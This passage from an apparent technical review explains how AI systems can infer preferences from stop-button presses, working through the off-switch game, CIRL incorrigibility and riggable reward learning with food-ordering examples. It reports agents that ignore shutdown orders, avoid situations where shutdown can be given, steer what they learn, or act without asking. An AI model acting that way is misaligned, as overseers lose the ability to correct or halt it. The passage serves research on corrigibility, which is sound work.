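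If a cancellation fee makes stopping worth −1, a press raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 94%, because a user who pays to stop the order probably dislikes the cake a lot. Silence lowers it only to 22%, since some users who don't want the cake will accept it to avoid the fee. An assistant that wrongly assumes stopping is free will therefore treat silence as stronger evidence than it is.

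The result also depends on β. In the original case, with no fee, a press gives 73% if β is 0.5 and 99.8% if β is 3. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by assuming that a person settles for good-enough options, which fall short of the best one by a fixed amount on average, and otherwise spreading the probabilities as evenly as possible. Each average loss corresponds to one value of β. In the party case, β = 1 means an average loss of 0.24 per decision. A designer may find it easier to judge whether that loss is realistic than whether β is 1.

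### Silence from someone who may not be looking

So far the user has been watching every order. Suppose instead that they look at the screen only 30% of the time, and can press only when they look. The probability of a press falls from 88% to 26% under the first hypothesis, and from 12% to 3.6% under the second. Both fall by the same factor, so a press still raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 88%. Silence now has a probability of 74% under the first hypothesis and 96% under the second, so it lowers the probability of the first only from 50% to 43%.

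A learner can still build up evidence from silence, but slowly. If the assistant repeatedly makes the same kind of order, it takes eight silences in a row to lower the probability of the first hypothesis below 12%, the level reached after a single silence from an attentive user. This calculation assumes that whether the user looks at one order is independent of whether they look at the next. If the user has gone on holiday, eight silences provide little more evidence than one.

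A learner that mistakes an inattentive user for an attentive one can become confident in the wrong conclusion. If it assumes the user is always watching, it calculates a 98% probability that the user wants the cakes after two silences. But a user who doesn't want them and looks only 30% of the time has a 54% chance of staying silent twice in a row.

A press keeps its full strength as evidence only if inattention is the only complication. Suppose a user who would otherwise have stayed silent presses by accident 5% of the time. A press then raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 84% if the user is always watching, but to 78% if they watch 30% of the time, because accidents make up a larger share of the inattentive user's presses. Attention can also depend on the order itself. If the assistant sounds an alert for expensive orders, users will flag those more often than cheap ones they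 dislike just as much, and a learner that doesn't know about the alert will attribute the difference to the users' preferences.

A learner can also draw information from the buttons a user did not press. If a user can either cancel an order or swap one dish for another, cancelling suggests that no available swap was good enough. Jeon and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated grid with a goal and patches of lava, where a person could switch a robot off or push it onto another path. In one layout every push led through lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A learner that considered the unused pushes became more confident that lava was bad than one that only compared switching the robot off with letting it continue.

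In another layout, the simulated person was better off pushing the robot than switching it off, and the learner could infer that reaching the goal mattered. These inferences assume that people choose sensibly between the controls. When the simulated person chose at random, a learner that assumed a sensible choice drew worse conclusions. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for such people. One example is a user who always cancels because the swap button is hidden in a menu.

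### Stops that come late

The off-switch formula compares the reward for halting with the reward for continuing. The two courses are the same up to the press, so any difference in reward must come from what the agent was about to do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this formula a stop constrains the reward function only along the route the agent was taking. For example, if a user stops an order of cake and wine, the assistant learns that the two together are worse than no order, but it learns nothing about fruit.

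Larian and colleagues compared stops with demonstrations, corrections and comparisons between two courses of action, all from a simulated expert. Stops narrowed down the reward function least, both with five pieces of feedback of each kind and with an unlimited supply. But in a grid with lava, when the simulation drew feedback at random, learners did better with stops than with comparisons, because the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they crossed.

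People may also stop an agent because of what it has already done. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, model a supervisor who loses patience as shortfall builds up. At each step,

accumulated shortfall = shortfall of this step + ρ × accumulated shortfall at the previous step

chance of a stop now, if none has come yet = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

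Here λ measures how strict the supervisor is, and ρ, which is at most 1, measures how well they remember earlier mistakes. To find the probability that the first stop comes at a given step, the learner multiplies the chances of no stop at each earlier step by the chance of a stop at the given step.

Suppose the assistant orders a three-course meal, one course at a time, and the user presses stop when it orders dessert. The learner considers two explanations. Either the starter and main course were mistakes and the dessert was fine, or only the dessert was a mistake. Each mistake has a shortfall of 1, and λ is 0.2. The user forgets nothing, so ρ is 1.

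| | Starter and main wrong | Only dessert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated shortfall at each course | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Chance of a stop at each course, if none yet | 18%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 0%, 18% |
| Chance that the first stop comes at dessert | 0.82 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 18% | 1 × 1 × 0.18 = 18% |

The two explanations predict the late press equally well, so a learner that started with even odds between them still has even odds. If it blamed the dessert because of the press's timing, it could stop ordering the only course the user liked.

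If the user has a short memory (ρ = 0.1), the accumulated shortfall at dessert in the first explanation is only 0.11, and the chance that the first stop comes there falls to 1.4%. The learner would then assign a 93% probability to the dessert being the mistake. Baur and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 in their simulations, so their simulated supervisors reacted mostly to the latest step. They note that a learner could also treat λ and ρ as unknown and infer them.

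If the meal ends without a stop, the model treats the observation as censored, the statistical term for when a study ends before the event of interest happens, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a drug trial. The learner knows only that the user's patience lasted for three courses. With ρ back at 1, the probability of no stop is 37% if the starter and main were wrong, 82% if only the dessert was wrong, and 100% if the whole meal was fine. If the three accounts were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a flawless meal rises to 46% and that of a meal with two mistakes falls to 17%. A longer run without a stop would be stronger evidence, because the user would have had more chances to press.

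In this model, the supervisor never stops an agent with no shortfall, so the learner must attribute every stop to a mistake, even if the supervisor pressed the button by accident. The model also has no separate term for the supervisor looking away. A designer could lower λ to make stops rarer, but that would represent a patient supervisor who sees everything rather than an absent one.

MAVRL estimates shortfalls using two neural networks. One estimates rewards, and the other estimates how good each action is if the agent acts well afterwards. Training penalises disagreement between the two. MAVRL can also learn from demonstrations, comparisons and ratings at the same time, using a separate probability formula for each. In several simulated tasks, adding stops to the other feedback led to better behaviour.

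### When an order and a press disagree

A user who flags their own order has given the learner two signals. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, and allow each kind of signal its own β, so the learner can treat people as more reliable when they press the button than when they give orders, or the reverse.

In the ten-evening record, the user ordered cake eight times and fruit twice, and flagged six of the cakes. Suppose the learner knows that one dessert is worth 1 more than the other, but not which one. Suppose also that it treats a press as a preference for the other dessert and silence as a preference for the one ordered. With β = 1 for both orders and presses, the learner ends at even odds, because the six extra cake orders favour cake as strongly as the six presses favour fruit, and the two silences after cake offset the two after fruit.

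If β is 2 for presses and still 1 for orders, the learner becomes 99.8% sure that the user prefers fruit. If β is 0.5 for presses, the learner is 95% sure that the user prefers cake. The record is the same in all three cases and can't show which β to use, so the designer's assumption about presses determines what the assistant orders.

These percentages also overstate how certain the learner should be, because multiplying the probabilities treats every order and press as independent once the learner knows the user's preference. If the same guilt about dessert caused all six presses, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

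## Theory of agents that can affect the button

In the calculations so far, the learner only waits for a press. An assistant that places orders also has some control over whether the user can press, because it can order outright or ask first, and it can choose whom to ask. Whether it has a reason to let the user decide depends on what it expects to gain from the answer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple version of this choice. A robot is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to get as much value as possible for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

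Suppose the food assistant is considering a large cake for a party. The order is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Ordering at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the user never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the user stops the bad orders and allows the good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure gains a little by waiting, for the same reason that free information never hurts someone who uses it well.

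Real users make mistakes. If the user decides wrongly with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, then

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

When the user's error rate is 40%, waiting for an answer is worth 2, the same as ordering at once. Above 40%, the assistant serves the user better by not asking. The threshold is 40% because an assistant that orders without asking is wrong 40% of the time. When a good order gains as much as a bad one loses, asking helps only if the user makes fewer mistakes than the assistant would. An assistant that is 90% sure an order is good should therefore stop asking once the user's error rate passes 10%.

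For the same reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive a general formula:

advantage of waiting = variance of the robot's estimate × how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value − distance of the average estimate from zero × chance that the person overrules the robot

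The part before the minus sign is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on the action's value. The part after it is what the robot would expect to lose if stops came at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence is not much use. The loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

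The game also assumes that asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that its main results depend on this assumption. Suppose each question annoys the user enough to reduce the payoff by 1, and the user makes no mistakes. An assistant that is 60% sure should still ask, since asking is worth 5 and ordering without asking is worth 2. At 95%, asking is worth 8.5 and ordering is worth 9, so it should order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that the robot may lose its incentive to keep the off switch if it can learn what it needs elsewhere.

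### When the agent is sure, or wrong

As the assistant learns more about its user, it becomes more certain and has less reason to wait. Suppose it is 99% sure that the user wants the cake, and it assumes that the user presses wrongly 5% of the time. After a press, it is still 84% sure that the user wants the cake, and it concludes that the press was probably a slip. That conclusion is reasonable if the 99% is well founded, but if it comes from a mistake in the assistant's model, a press is too weak to correct it, and if the assistant were completely certain, no press would change its belief at all.

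Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), gives an example of such a mistake. An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky option's value. The agent should infer it from the person's orders, which it assumes are almost always right. In one game in ten, however, the programmers have put a plus sign where a minus should be, so the agent treats the risky option as worth either 2 or 54.

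The faulty agent takes the risky option whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Under its model, a sensible person would always order the risky option, so it can only interpret any other order as a mistake. In 5% of games the risky option loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The person can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

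If the programmers instead write a fixed rule that makes the agent obey every shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe option and shut the agent down if it does something else. This earns 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. But the rule works only when the person can give the order, and Carey shows that a faulty agent can have an incentive to avoid those situations. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes even a working agent switch itself off. Giving it the same reward it would otherwise have earned works only if the agent loses some reward by avoiding the button.

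The theorems about the off-switch game don't apply to Carey's agent because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given its evidence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the problem as uncertainty that the designers specified inappropriately. Someone who favours uncertain agents can therefore reply that the sign error is to blame, not uncertainty itself, and that any method fails if people program it wrongly.

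The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much with an off switch, which people need most when something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that an agent could rely on uncertainty alone only if it were uncertain about everything that might matter, and that no computer could do the necessary calculations. Carey prefers designs in which shutdown depends on one small module that programmers can check.

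*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates shutdown from the agent's other goals. It proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction throughout a class of environments, some of which let the agent tamper with its reward. It proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements. With this design, the assistant would stop when told to, no matter how sure it was about the cake.

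### Agents that can steer what they learn

An agent that acts while it is still learning its reward function may also benefit from learning one that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor.

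A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". This process is riggable because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that are outside its control, and influenceable otherwise. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent. The child then has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process isn't riggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the answer. If the parents always agree, the answer is the same whichever parent the child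 asks, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why being unriggable may not be enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's reward function rewards winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is easier than winning.

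They also tested simulated agents in a small grid. An agent starts with money on the square above it and a stethoscope on the square below. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and every move costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives each career half weight if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would get by going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer as correct, which gives these scores:

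| What the agent knows | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Visits nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer: 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |
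| The parents agree, but not what they agree on | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. It scores 4.9 by its own estimate, because it gives banking half weight and so values the money at 5. Someone watching only that score would think the agent was doing well. Armstrong and colleagues designed the grid to produce such failures, so the scores illustrate the definitions but don't show how often practical systems would behave this way.

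They also prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a course of action that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. A riggable process has no such guarantee. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either career, and the child still knows what each parent will say. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father, so it asks the mother, even though the reduction makes this the worse choice for both a banker and a doctor.

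The counterfactual agent avoids these problems because its actions can't change what the mother would have said. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to instructions in an envelope. An agent told to follow whatever someone writes in the envelope during the next hour can write its own instructions. If it is told instead to follow what people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by doing so. A designer could tell the food assistant to learn from the presses the user would have made with the menu in alphabetical order. The assistant couldn't change those presses by rearranging the menu, so it would have no reason to try, but it would have to estimate them.

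### Steering a learner that uses Bayes' rule

A comment in the discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* argues that designers who specify how preferences lead to observations will naturally treat those preferences as a cause of what the agent sees, not a result of what it does. The Bayesian assistant works this way. In the earlier party example, a press raised the probability that the user didn't want the cake from 50% to 88%, and silence lowered it to 12%. Both responses were equally likely, so the probability still averaged 50% across them.

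The average also stays at 50% if the user looks at the screen only 30% of the time, provided the assistant knows this. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the user is always watching, it lowers the probability to 12% after each silence, and silence occurs 85% of the time. The average then falls to 0.15 × 88% + 0.85 × 12%, or about 23%. An assistant that can affect how often the user looks can therefore change what it learns on average, which makes the process riggable. The guarantee depends on the model of the user, as it did in the off-switch game.

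Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, but they often add a button because they can't settle everything beforehand.

### Interruptions that should not affect learning

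By contrast, Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents should learn the same behaviour whether or not anyone interrupts them.

Suppose the assistant picks a shop and then places an order. One shop sells fruit worth 3 and the other sells cake worth 2. For a month, someone cancels half the fruit orders because the shop's card reader is being repaired. An assistant that values each shop by its average result will rate the fruit shop at 1.5 and switch to cake, which is the wrong choice once the card reader works again.

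Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, avoids this bias. It values the fruit shop at 3 because it counts only the best action available after choosing the shop, which is to complete the order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classifies this approach as "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if it will always act optimally in future and disregards possible interruptions. The agent still has to complete some orders to learn what they are worth, so Orseau and Armstrong limit how often interruptions can occur.

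But suppose the user cancelled those orders because the fruit was rotten, and the assistant's reward function ignores freshness. The Q-learning assistant would keep choosing the same shop. An assistant that treated each cancellation as evidence would change its estimate of the fruit, but it would also draw the wrong conclusion from the broken card reader. An assistant can avoid both errors only if it knows why the user cancelled the order.

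Safe interruptibility makes sense when designers trust the reward function and people stop the agent for other reasons, such as repairs or tests. Treating a stop as evidence makes more sense when designers doubt the reward function and the person has seen enough to judge the decision. In either case, pressing a button could halt the order and bring up a question about whether the order itself was wrong. Only a "yes" would then affect what the assistant learned about the user's tastes.

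### When the person cannot see everything

In the off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider cases in which the person and the agent each know something that the other doesn't. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

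| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user does best to press "off" on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to let the code run on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This gives an average result of 1. The agent and user can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user follows the same rule as before, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

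In this example, the user is perfectly rational and the agent wants exactly what the user wants, but under the best plan the agent still bypasses the user half the time. When the agent runs legacy code without asking, the user has no chance to press the button, so a learner shouldn't treat the lack of a press as approval.

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always wait without doing worse if the user knows everything it knows. If the agent knows everything the user knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the agent wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent's best plan is always to wait if the user can see only the first digit, but to wait for only one of two types of code if the user can see the full version number. Letting the agent send the user a limited number of messages can also reduce waiting,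 though an agent that can report everything it has seen can always wait.

These plans maximise the payoffs in the game. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave out things the user cares about, which would make an agent that maximises them by acting alone more worrying. Their proofs cover a single decision with free feedback and a rational user, and do not show how often such cases arise in practice.

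A person who can't see everything may also give misleading feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, although it was sometimes only in front of the ball. If the learner knows what the evaluators believed, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping. The same approach would help with the user who mistakes sugar-free cake for ordinary cake. The learner would count their presses against ordinary cake, which is what they thought they were flagging. Similar mistakes can affect language models trained on user ratings.

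Lang and Forré represent what a person believes as a list of features, and assume that

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the person believes the feature is present × how much they value it)

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| What Alice believes the story contains | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
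| Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

The second story implies that non-linear storytelling is worth 1 minus the value of moral lessons. Putting this into the equation for the fourth story gives −1 for moral lessons and 2 for non-linear storytelling. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness.

This works because the four stories provide enough different combinations of features. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and fails to notice a security flaw in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes there is a flaw, the ratings don't show how much they dislike flaws. A reward function that rewards security flaws would fit the ratings just as well as one that penalises them. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though they still miss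 the original flaw.

Lang and Forré prove that a learner can recover the person's values if it can build the features of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting the feature combinations that the person believed they were rating. This proof requires the learner to know those beliefs and assumes that people can give exact numerical ratings. They also show that the learner can use an approximate model of the person's beliefs if the model can represent the true values and ratings and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models, but do not test the idea.

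## Simulated tests of what happens when the model of the person is wrong

The formulas for interpreting a press or a silence work if people behave as the formulas assume. In a simulation, researchers can make people behave differently and measure the damage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers write a true reward function, such as 3 for fruit, 2 for cake and 0 for stale bread.
2. A simulated person uses it to give demonstrations, comparisons or stops, with whatever errors the researchers choose.
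3. A learner sees only this feedback and infers a reward function from it, using a model of the person that may be wrong.
4. An agent acts on the inferred rewards, and the researchers score its behaviour by the true ones.

One common score is

scaled shortfall = 1 − (value of the agent's behaviour − value of random behaviour) / (best possible value − value of random behaviour)

A score of 0 means the agent does as well as if it knew the true reward function, and 1 means it does no better than chance. Picking one of the three desserts at random earns 1.67 on average, so an assistant that always orders cake scores 1 − 0.33/1.33 = 0.75.

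In a simulation, researchers can change one assumption and hold everything else fixed, so they can show that a particular mistake is enough to mislead a learner, and how badly. They can't show how often real people behave in ways that would mislead it. Simulations also make the task easier than it would be in practice, because the learner usually starts with a complete list of the kinds of things the person cares about. In a grid of coloured squares, that list contains only the colours, but a real user may care about something that no designer thought of.

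### Trusting people too much

Many researchers set the rationality coefficient β to 1 for every kind of feedback, or leave it out of the formula, which is equivalent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this practice. A simulated person gave five demonstrations, five comparisons between routes, or five stops in a 10 × 10 grid with four colours of square. To give a stop, the person chose the point where the robot's planned route should end, so the choice set contained every point on that route.

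The learner used β = 1, the true β, or a fitted β. To fit β, the researchers had the simulated person give feedback on four reward functions that the learner already knew, then chose the β that made this feedback most likely. For all three kinds of feedback, when the person made many errors, the learner with the fitted β did much better than the one that assumed β = 1 and about as well as the one that knew the true β.

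Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. A higher β makes a press stronger evidence, as in the party example, so a mistaken press misleads the learner more. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits the feedback at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. The researchers therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to guess low.

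Underestimating β still causes problems. At β = 0, the learner ignores the feedback altogether. In the simulations, underestimates hardly affected the agent's behaviour but made the inferred rewards less accurate. They can also lead a learner to request the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people make many errors, and less informative when they make few. In one test, the simulated person was careless with demonstrations and very reliable with comparisons. A learner that assumed β = 1 for both did worse mainly because it requested the wrong kind of feedback.

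Guessing low doesn't help with the conflict between the cake user's orders and presses either. Trusting the presses less gives the orders more influence, which is cautious only if the designer has reason to think the orders are more reliable.

People also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave too little weight to later rewards, people who paid most attention to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic about what would happen. Fitting β helped the learner with demonstrations from the first two groups, but not from the optimists. When one person had both of the first two biases, the scaled shortfall was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew exactly how the person was biased.

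For stops from a short-sighted person, however, fitting β improved the results only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Stops are the closest of the three kinds of feedback to a flag, so there is little reason to expect from these results that fitting β would correct for a short-sighted user's presses.

The study also included seven real people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons but no stops. The researchers told them how much each colour was worth. They deliberately made routes hard to demonstrate by having the marker move six squares a second and keep sliding if the participant didn't press a key. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

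Fitting β this way requires people to pursue a goal someone else has given them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory. It could also mislead the learner about the cake user. If asked to order for a stranger who likes fruit, the user would order fruit every time, because the stranger's dessert doesn't tempt them. The learner would fit a high β and then trust the user's own cake orders far too much.

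### The wrong list of options

A learner can have the right β and still be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one beside it. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes paying more.

The paper classifies these errors by how the learner's list of options differs from the person's, and by whether the best option was available to the person. To compare the classes, the researchers used four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and drew pairs of lists at random. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route on their own list. The losses below are relative to a learner that had the right list, so a negative loss means the wrong list helped.

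| Class | The learner's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

In at least half the cases in every class, the error did not make the learner's behaviour worse. B3's high average comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 in a grid where the goal was worth 2.

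Swapping the learner's list with the person's turns an A1 error into an A2 error with the opposite effect. The paper proves that the average loss is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either list. The errors still matter for a particular assistant, because a designer who habitually leaves out options will get the A1 loss every time, and the learner will also tend to be overconfident.

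One of the grids shows how a B3 error can reverse what the learner infers. The true reward function penalises both lava and every step. The person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and both through lava, and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list contains this route but not the other. It also contains several shorter routes with less lava, which the person could not have demonstrated. The person's route is the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the learner infers that they like lava and want to take as long as possible.

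If the learner's list had included both of the person's real routes and the extra ones, the error would have been B2. The learner would have seen the person reject a route with more lava and correctly inferred that lava is bad. It would still have thought that the person liked long routes, because the list contained shorter routes with the same amount of lava.

These lists were random, but an ordinary habit of thought can have a similar effect. People tend to assume that they should finish at a goal, so in a fifth grid the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This excluded a route that avoided the lava, and the person demonstrated a long route through the lava instead. The learner treated the safer route as one the person had considered and rejected, and lost 0.666 as a result.

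### A button out of reach

The paper recommends that designers include too many options rather than too few, since this makes B3 errors less likely. But that advice can backfire with a button. If the assistant orders a large cake while the user is on a plane and can't press stop, the learner's list of options still contains both pressing and staying silent.

A learner that assumes the user could have pressed the button will infer too much from the silence, as it would with a user who isn't looking at the screen. Here the silence carries no information, because this user would have been silent whether or not they wanted the cake.

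If the user doesn't want the cake, the error strictly belongs to class B2, because the best option, pressing, was not available to them. B2 errors were fairly mild in the grids. The paper explains that when the learner's list includes all the person's options, the learner will normally see the person turn down something worse than what they chose. This protects the learner only if the person had at least two options. If silence was the only one, it can be the worst option on the learner's list, and the learner then updates directly away from the truth.

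A user may also have an option the learner doesn't know about. Suppose the user in the party example can give an unwanted cake to the neighbours, a nuisance worth −0.5. Stopping the order is still worth 0, eating the cake is worth −2 or +2, and β is 1. A user who doesn't want the cake now presses only 57% of the time, because giving it away is nearly as good as cancelling it. A user who does want it still presses about 11% of the time.

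If the learner knew this, silence would lower its probability that the cake is unwanted from 50% to 32%, but without that knowledge the probability falls to 12%. The missing option causes a much smaller error after a press, when the learner raises the probability to 88% instead of 84%. In this example, then, a press is still good evidence when the learner has left out an option, but silence is much weaker evidence than it seems.

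If a learner sees a person choose something that isn't on its list, it can tell that the list is wrong. The paper suggests that the learner should then fall back on some safe behaviour. That wouldn't help here, because giving the cake to the neighbours looks just like silence to the assistant. The researchers tested only demonstrations, so the losses in their grids don't show how large the losses would be for button presses.

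### What stops add to other feedback

Baur and colleagues tested whether several kinds of feedback correct one another's errors, using their method for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. In small grids, the learner got different information from each kind. A demonstration made it confident about the squares on the expert's route but left it uncertain elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, though the learner sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Stops clearly marked the dangerous areas but gave little guidance on where to go instead.

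Stops were therefore most useful alongside something that showed the learner what to aim for. In a grid where only the goal brought a reward, a learner given one demonstration scored 95, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and near-optimal behaviour 100. Adding 256 stops raised the score to 100. Some gains of this kind come simply from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, learners in the grids often did better with one informative kind than with a mixture of all four.

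They then made the learner's model of the person wrong, one kind of feedback at a time. For stops, the learner assumed a supervisor twenty times as strict as the simulated one. In the example of the three-course meal, where the starter and main were mistakes, a learner that assumes λ = 0.2 expects a 37% chance that a user with a perfect memory will sit through the meal without pressing stop. If λ is really 0.01, the chance is 95%, and the learner mistakes the user's patience for approval.

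In two of the grids, a learner with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance when its model of the stops, the comparisons or the ratings was wrong. Learners with only one kind of feedback and the same sort of error kept as little as 10%.

Demonstrations were the exception. When the learner's model of the demonstrator was wrong, its performance fell to between 38% and 50% of the original, about as low as when all four models were wrong. In each grid, the learner had only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. But it assumed that the demonstrator had a β of 10, when the true value was 0.1, so it mistook a careless demonstration for expert work and let it outweigh the hundreds of other signals.

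An assistant that treats orders as demonstrations could have the same problem with the cake user. If it assumes that the user orders like an expert, even many button presses may not change what it infers. The experiment is only a rough guide to that case because the simulated person stopped an agent and never flagged their own demonstration. The errors also differed in size between the kinds of feedback, so the results don't prove that misjudging demonstrations is always the most dangerous.

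All the feedback in these tests was artificial, and Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be biased or inconsistent in other ways. Their simulated supervisor followed the same formula the learner used, and the learner was wrong only about how strict the supervisor was. The tests don't show what would happen if the supervisor looked away or pressed the button by accident.

Larian and colleagues studied how much a learner can infer from stops when its model of the person is right. Their simulated teacher has the true reward function and makes no mistakes. It chooses a small set of grids that together reveal as much as possible about the rewards, and chooses which feedback to give in each. With stops alone, a learner taught this way behaved perfectly in new grids without lava and almost perfectly in new grids with lava.

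To achieve this, the teacher had to give stops in an average of 12 different lava grids, compared with 7.5 for comparisons and 5.5 for demonstrations. In the grids without lava, stops required slightly fewer grids than comparisons did. Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous if another environment offers choices that the first one doesn't. For example, a user could flag every bad order from a shop that sells only cake, and the assistant would still not know what to order from a greengrocer.

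### A different β for each answer

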